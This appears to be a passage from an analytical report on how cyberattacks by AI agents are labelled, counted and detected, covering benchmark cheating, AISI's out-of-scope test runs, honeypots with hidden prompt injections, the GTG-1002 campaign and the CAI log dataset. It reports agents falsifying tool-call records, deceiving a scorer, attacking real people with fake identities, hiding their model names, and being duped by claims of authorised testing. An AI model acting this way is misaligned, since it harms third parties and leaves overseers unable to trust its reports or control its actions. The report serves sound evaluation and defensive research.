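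Some of the numbers also depend heavily on definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

### Why the benchmark could not measure the agents

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent that follows the rules can therefore score at most 60–70%, and a higher score would be evidence of cheating or of mistakes in the list of impossible tasks. The agents that began looking for shortcuts had usually been given an impossible task, so these tasks also influenced the agents' behaviour.

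Once the agents were sharing results, their runs were no longer independent, so their scores would not measure what one agent could do alone. A pass could reflect the work of hundreds of agents. Cooperation could also lower scores, since some agents volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while providing information to the others.

The incident also exposes a weakness in using agent logs as ground truth. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. A labeller who matched those commands to network traffic would label the traffic wrongly. The investigators found only falsified calls that were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An evaluator needs at least one other record, such as a packet capture, kept on a system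 the agent cannot reach.

Other records did contain warnings. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system, which led to a security investigation. The company made changes and restarted its experiments three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), the company traced the behaviour back to May and described the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7–13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier events.

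In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Detecting one known incident after the event is weak evidence that a detector works. To judge the safeguards, we would also need their recall on other incidents and their false-positive rate on ordinary research.

### Counting actions outside the scope

Also in July, AISI found agents attacking real people and organisations during its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

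AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. OpenAI explains in its account of the tests that AISI's instructions identified the range's networks as in scope and named several systems as out of scope. The instructions did not cover what the agents could do on the internet. AISI intended the agents to attack only the range, and counted distinct actions that went beyond this limit.

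Security staff discovered the problem on 28 July, when their monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI then searched all 122 runs with automated tools and had experts review them. The network alert led the staff to one run, and AISI needed the transcripts to find the rest.

The choice of unit matters here as much as it does for detectors.

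| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent incidents. The runs are not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 30%.

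AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes, including mistakes in some prompts that made the agents believe they had to leave the intended scope to solve the task. But agents also left the scope in runs where they had the information they needed to succeed. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. The software developer Simon Willison finds the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing safeguards. AISI had found the same setup acceptable with earlier models and concedes that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough.

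Fully simulated tests avoid this danger because even the out-of-scope targets are part of the range. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes independent evaluations in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers. A supply-chain attack reaches its final target through software that the target depends on.

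OpenAI's own figures for Astra are much better. According to Socket, OpenAI found that Astra went beyond the authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of figures can be correct, because an agent may stay in scope on one kind of task but not on another. A 0% rate on one set of tasks therefore doesn't show that a model stays in scope generally.

Evaluators should report attempted and completed out-of-scope attacks separately. Completed attacks are a poor measure of an agent's willingness to leave its scope, because they also depend on its skill. If two models each attempt an out-of-scope attack in 30% of runs, but one completes 90% of its attempts and the other 20%, they complete attacks in 27% and 6% of runs.

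### When the agent knows it is in a test

An agent that recognises a simulation may attack a stranger's computer because it assumes the computer is not real. Its violation rate in the test would then be higher than in ordinary use. An agent that expects evaluators to read its transcript may behave better than usual. It could also hide a skill by failing on purpose, which would lower its attack score.

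The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence that beliefs about a test can change behaviour. The agents knew somebody would score them, and spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, because they thought seeing one would disqualify them.

AISI cannot say when the agents in its 122 runs understood that they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed that the people they contacted were part of the exercise. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its test environment. METR also warns that if later models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to avoid detection.

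One way to measure the effect is to run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder company names, and one without. A difference in violation rates would show that those signs affect the agent's behaviour. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests. Mentions of a test in the chain of thought can help show whether it did, but AISI's experience with cheating suggests that their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't.

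### Remedies and what they cost

Private tasks prevent an agent from finding a published solution. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests go further by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw, so there is no prepared solution to leak. But a failed attempt on these tests is hard to interpret, as it is on any network with no known way in. Outside researchers cannot check private tasks for mistakes, and the tasks may not stay private, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends the task to the company that runs the model.

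Generating a new random secret for every run is easy and would have prevented agents from calculating ExploitGym's flags. It doesn't stop an agent from following a published walkthrough to the new flag or stealing the secret from the evaluator.

Checking beforehand that every task has a solution would remove one common reason for cheating. AISI now plans to do this. One of its other cyber tests was accidentally impossible, and the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. For a difficult task, the check may require an expert to complete the whole attack. An evaluator could deliberately keep a few impossible tasks, since a pass on one would reveal cheating, but they should run only where the agent can't reach anything real.

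Transcript review can find faults that a verifier misses, but it is slow and expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. Language models make large reviews possible, but they need the same checks as any other detector, including a human review of some runs that they did not flag. Review after a run cannot prevent harm, so AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during the run. It is also tightening limits on internet access, which makes a test safer but less like a real attack.

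Written scope rules let reviewers check whether an agent's action was allowed. They should specify the permitted systems, what the agent may do on the internet, and whether it may search for solutions or contact people. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators using the same benchmark agree on such rules, because otherwise their scores are hard to compare. Agents may still disobey the rules. ExploitGym instructed its agents to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

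Evaluators should also publish violations separately from success. For 100 runs on the three-machine network, the result might look like this:

| | Read the customer table | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules | 30 | 35 |
| Broke a rule or left the scope | 20 | 15 |

The agent succeeded within the rules in 30% of runs and by any means in 50%, and it broke the rules in 35%. A single success rate would not show the 15 runs in which the agent broke the rules and failed. To find such runs, reviewers have to check failed runs as carefully as successful ones.

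A company that wants to hire the agent for authorised testing needs the 30% and 35% figures. Someone estimating the danger from criminals may care more about the 50% figure, but only if criminals could use the same shortcuts. Criminals can break into a supplier to reach a customer table, but stealing the canary from the evaluator's computer would give them no customer data.

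## Labels from real attacks

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail because OpenAI had run the agents and kept most of their transcripts. Criminals don't share their transcripts, so anyone labeling their attacks must rely on partial records, mainly from honeypots, AI model providers, and victims' investigations.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Which attacks it covers |
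|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Every request and command that reaches the decoy | The attacker's instructions and other targets | Those by attackers who find the decoy and don't recognise it |
| Model provider's session records | Prompts, the model's replies, and the results that the harness returns to the model | Work done by hand, by other software or with another company's model | Misuse that the provider notices |
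| Victim's investigation | Surviving host and network logs, and the damage | The attacker's own computer, and anything the victim did not log | Intrusions that somebody noticed and could afford to investigate |

If a criminal's agent reads the customer table in the three-machine network, the provider has a record of the agent's login command but may not know whose database the agent logged in to. The company recorded the login but can't tell whether an agent or a person chose it. A honeypot on the same network records nothing if the agent never touches it.

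One attack can also involve several AI providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government and water systems, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Neither company's records alone would have covered everything the models did.

Victims sometimes find direct evidence of AI. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, malware that queried a language model for commands while running. An agent on the attacker's own computer leaves no such evidence. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* explains that a single log entry often contains too little information to tell malicious activity from benign, so investigators have to combine many logs with knowledge of the network involved.

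### Recognising an agent at a honeypot

A honeypot avoids much of that work because it has no legitimate users. But most of its visitors are simple attack scripts, and a few are people, so its operator still has to pick out the AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe a decoy they built at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. It imitates a server that accepts remote logins. In its welcome message, the output of common commands and some files, they hid prompt injections, which are texts that try to give a language model new instructions. One says that a secret command requires the name of the first US president. An ordinary script ignores this, but a language model may answer it.

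A curious person might answer too, so the researchers also measured response times. In their own tests, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because most scripts are also that fast.

| Visitor | Answers the hidden text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack script | Very unlikely | Usually |
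| Person | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| Language-model agent | Often | Often, if the model is fast |

One visitor answered the hidden text but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person, although they can't rule out a slow agent. Another visitor responded in a median of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests, but did not reveal its instructions when asked.

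Their paper reports eight suspected agents in 8,130,731 interactions over about three months. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has later totals that run into December 2025:

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Interactions | 16,629,593 |
| Suspected agents (answered the hidden text) | 14 |
| Confirmed agents (also replied quickly) | 3 |

The three confirmed cases seem to be among the 14 suspected ones, which leaves 11 that passed only the text test. The 14 cases came from seven addresses. Two neighbouring addresses account for six of the cases, so there may have been fewer than seven attackers.

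"Confirmed" means only that a visitor passed both tests. Nobody has published a harness log or an operator's account that could verify the label. With 16.6 million interactions, an error rate of one in a million would produce about 17 false suspects, more than the project has found. The real error rate is probably much lower, because a script is unlikely to give a president's name by chance.

The counts are a poor estimate of how many attackers use AI because interactions greatly outnumber attackers. One address made 156,368 attempts. The tests may also miss newer agents, since a model that reasons at length before it acts will look as slow as a person, and newer models are better at recognising prompt injections.

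Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues tested how five newer models respond to such text. In 30 runs, the injection asked the agent to send its model's name to a particular address. The agent sent something in 27 runs, but never the right name. The researchers could judge how the agent saw the request in 21 runs. It recognised the injection in all 21, and in 12 it concluded that the machine was a honeypot or a trap. Hidden text can therefore still expose an agent, but it can also warn the agent's operator.

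Careful attackers may avoid the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% when it did not. Default settings make honeypots easier to identify. According to Bridges and colleagues, earlier researchers found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet with 20 signatures.

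Bridges and colleagues also describe a "data desert", in which public honeypots collect huge amounts of traffic, but mostly from unsophisticated attackers. Honeypot labels therefore probably overrepresent careless agents.

### Inferring the model and harness

The honeypot method in *Say Shibboleth* (November 2026) has reliable training labels because Pasquini and colleagues launched every attack themselves. They generally ran six attacks for each pair of model and harness, choosing at random from seven objectives such as collecting passwords or gaining access quietly. The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several from DeepSeek and Qwen. Few were top proprietary models, because most of those refused the attack tasks.

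The accuracy of about 90% comes mainly from agents stating their model's name when a service requires it. The table shows results for two of the decoy services, a tool server and a desk that handles change requests.

| Evidence | Tool server | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88% | 90% |
| Wording only | 45% | 54% |
| Stated name, or wording if there is no valid name | 91% | 92% |

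Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the wording does provide evidence, but much weaker evidence than a name. On the tool server, accuracy from wording alone fell to 36% when the attack's objective was absent from the training data.

In 32% of runs, the agent stated at least one false name for itself, usually that of a retired model. During one run, Grok 4.6 identified itself in 69 different ways. The researchers therefore use the first valid name that isn't on a list of names that agents often give falsely. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when using the first name stated.

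The researchers then told six models to hide their identity by giving a particular false name. They did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy from wording alone fell only from 81% to 77%. But this test was easier than the main one because it used six models and one objective, and the classifier already had examples of every model, harness and objective.

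Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring a stated model name unless the classifier has examples of that model. This raised accuracy in the concealment test from 8% to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models outside the classifier's collection. The rule would accept the false name of a model in the collection, so the 79% does not measure how well the method would handle such names.

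The 92% accuracy for harnesses comes from fixed tests that use signs such as how long a harness waits before it stops a slow command. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of that harness from those of the model.

A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the system identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the experiments. The wording classifier can only choose a model it was trained on, so the model's name must have come from the agent. The researchers give no accuracy figure for real attacks because they don't know which systems the attackers used.

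Attackers occasionally expose which AI system they used. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, identified DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent in one campaign from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left accessible. If a honeypot had recorded the same campaign, researchers could have compared the honeypot's inference about the attacker with those files.

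### What Anthropic counted in GTG-1002

A model provider can see far more of an agent's work than a honeypot operator can. In September 2025, Anthropic detected attacks by GTG-1002, a group that used Claude Code, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the "tactical work" independently, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also reports that requests came at rates that would be physically impossible for people. Those rates are good evidence of automation, but they aren't enough on their own to calculate the share of work the AI did independently.

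The percentage depends on what Anthropic counted, which it describes in different ways. The full report refers to tactical work but gives the humans' share as 10–20% of "total effort". In a shorter summary, Anthropic says AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each campaign.

An agent's share of the actions in an attack can differ greatly from its share of the working time. If an agent executes 900 commands that take six seconds each, and its operator writes 100 instructions that take two minutes each, the agent performs 90% of the actions but accounts for only 90 of the 290 minutes of work, or 31%.

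A count of actions also gives little weight to decisions. People started each GTG-1002 campaign, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, and approved the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines. Each approval might be one action among thousands, but the attack needed it to proceed.

A separate program may have done some of the work instead of Claude or a person. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic's description of this program, which split the attack into tasks, tracked its progress and managed the transitions between phases. Anyone comparing GTG-1002 with another campaign needs to know whether the 80–90% includes the program's work. Anything the attackers did without Claude might not appear in Anthropic's records.

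The session records were also unreliable about purpose and results. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that the attackers told Claude it was helping authorised security testers. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic could label the campaign as malicious only by looking beyond the attackers' stated purpose.

Outsiders could verify very little. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can search for, but Anthropic published none. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission and said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another researcher, Daniel Card, called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt".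 BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and received no answer, according to Digitpatrox.

The complaint about missing indicators is fair, but indicators would not have settled the dispute about autonomy. They could help other organisations find the same intrusion in their logs, whereas checking the 80–90% estimate requires the session records. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques does not contradict the estimate, since an agent can use old techniques without much human help.

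The 80–90% figure is a company's estimate of what its own product did, and the company published no method that another team could repeat. An independent review, like the one by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, could have tested the estimate without publishing victims' data.

### The CAI dataset

The developer of a harness can collect session logs from many users and models. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs from CAI, an open-source harness for security work developed by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The logs run from March 2025 to May 2026 and contain about 26 million user prompts, along with the models' replies, commands and results.

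CAI sends these logs to the company unless the user turns this off. The documentation explains this, and the company relies on its "legitimate interest" under European data protection law rather than on consent. Mayoral-Vilches says users know about the logging, but leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence that they do.

The owners of the targeted systems had no such choice. At least 1,059 sessions contain a password, key or other credential that the user pasted into a prompt, and 1,758 contain identifiers of production systems. Mayoral-Vilches recommends removing sensitive data but appears to leave that step to the recipients. Only partner organisations and customers can get the dataset, which limits misuse but also prevents most researchers from checking the labels.

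The dataset is not a representative sample of attackers. It leaves out people who use other harnesses or turn logging off, and criminals have an obvious reason to avoid being logged. About 68,000 logs, or 30%, come from administrator accounts or unidentified users, which Mayoral-Vilches says are typically laboratory machines and automated systems. The dataset also includes more than 100,000 calls to each of several experimental versions of a small Qwen model, so part of it probably records research experiments.

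The locations are uncertain too. Of the 16,768 internet addresses, 12,730 map to a single point in Vitoria-Gasteiz, the city where Alias Robotics is based. Mayoral-Vilches attributes this to a geolocation service that returns that point when it can't find a better location. He says that Europe has 85.7% of contributors after these addresses are removed, but this cannot be right, because the figure includes 12,284 European addresses and only 4,038 addresses would remain in the whole dataset.

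Simple rules label each prompt by its text:

| Label | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Offensive | 36.4% |
| Attacker intent | 20.1% |
| Business or integration value | 27.5% |
| Defensive | 4.4% |

Mayoral-Vilches says that offensive and attacker-intent prompts together make up the majority. A prompt can have more than one label, so this is true only if the two groups overlap little. If every attacker-intent prompt is also offensive, the two groups together make up 36.4% of prompts.

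A prompt's text also gives little evidence of whether the user had permission. The phrase "CTF challenge" appears about 2.7 million times, which suggests a lot of practice work. Mayoral-Vilches points out that training platforms account for only about 0.7% of the web addresses in the prompts, but many exercises run on private networks and would not be counted.

He presents one session of about an hour and a half as an example of what criminals can do with AI. The prompts mention stolen keys and keeping access after an engagement ends, so a malicious purpose is plausible. But they also jump between unrelated technologies, which would also fit someone testing which requests a model refuses. The results in the log might show whether the commands worked, but not whether the target's owner had agreed to them.

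The dataset could still help researchers study how people steer attack agents, including when they correct mistakes or switch models. It is less useful for testing detectors, because it contains the attacker's side of each session but not the target's telemetry. Researchers could repeat selected sessions on a cyber range to produce that telemetry.

### Attacks that nobody has found

Every source above contains only the attacks that somebody noticed or chose to record. The remaining traffic is unlabelled and may include other attacks. If an evaluator treats it all as benign, any undiscovered attacks will distort both recall and precision.

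Suppose a company suffers 100 attacks in a year. Its detector raises 60 alarms, 30 for real attacks and 30 for harmless activity. Investigators confirm 18 of the 30 real attacks. Customers report two attacks that the detector missed, so the company knows of 20 attacks.

| | Calculated from known attacks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18 / 20 = 90% | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Precision | 18 / 60 = 30% | 30 / 60 = 50% |

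Measured recall is three times the true recall because most of the known attacks were found only by the detector. Measured precision is too low because 12 of the alerts counted as false alarms were real attacks that nobody could confirm. A new detector trained on these labels would learn to treat the 80 unknown attacks as normal.

Analysts can improve the estimate of precision by investigating the alarms more carefully. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the attacks that raised no alarm. Known attacks would give a fair estimate of recall only if they were a representative sample of all attacks and were found without the detector's help.

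Two separate lists of attacks can suggest how many are missing from both. If one list has n₁ attacks, the other has n₂, and m attacks appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, a provider might identify 40 intrusions and victims might report 30, with six on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 6, or 200, although only 64 are known. This assumes that being on one list does not make an intrusion more likely to be on the other. If the provider warns victims, who then report the intrusion, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Noisy intrusions that both sources find easily have the same effect.

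A company can measure recall more directly by planting attacks. It authorises a team or an agent to attack its network at random times, without telling the analysts, and keeps a full record of each attempt. If the detector catches 26 of 40 planted attacks, its estimated recall is 65%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 50–78%.

The same result can be used to estimate how many real attacks the detector missed. If it found 13 during the same period, there were probably about 20 in total (13 / 0.65), so it missed about seven. Using the ends of the interval for recall gives a total of 17 to 26. Finding no real attacks would not prove that there were none, because a detector with 65% recall has about a 12% chance of missing both of two independent attacks.

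These estimates assume that real attacks are as easy to detect as the planted ones. If the detector catches only 30% of real attacks, its 13 detections imply about 43 attacks instead of 20. The planted attacks should therefore be run by people as well as by several models and harnesses, and should start from different parts of the network. The company should publish recall for each kind of attack.

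Honeypot operators and model providers can use the same method. Palisade Research could send known agents, scripts and people to its decoy and count how many of each pass its two tests. A provider could have its staff run authorised attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many its monitoring detects. Adding legitimate security work that resembles the attacks would also let the provider measure its false-positive rate, which it can't do with planted attacks alone.
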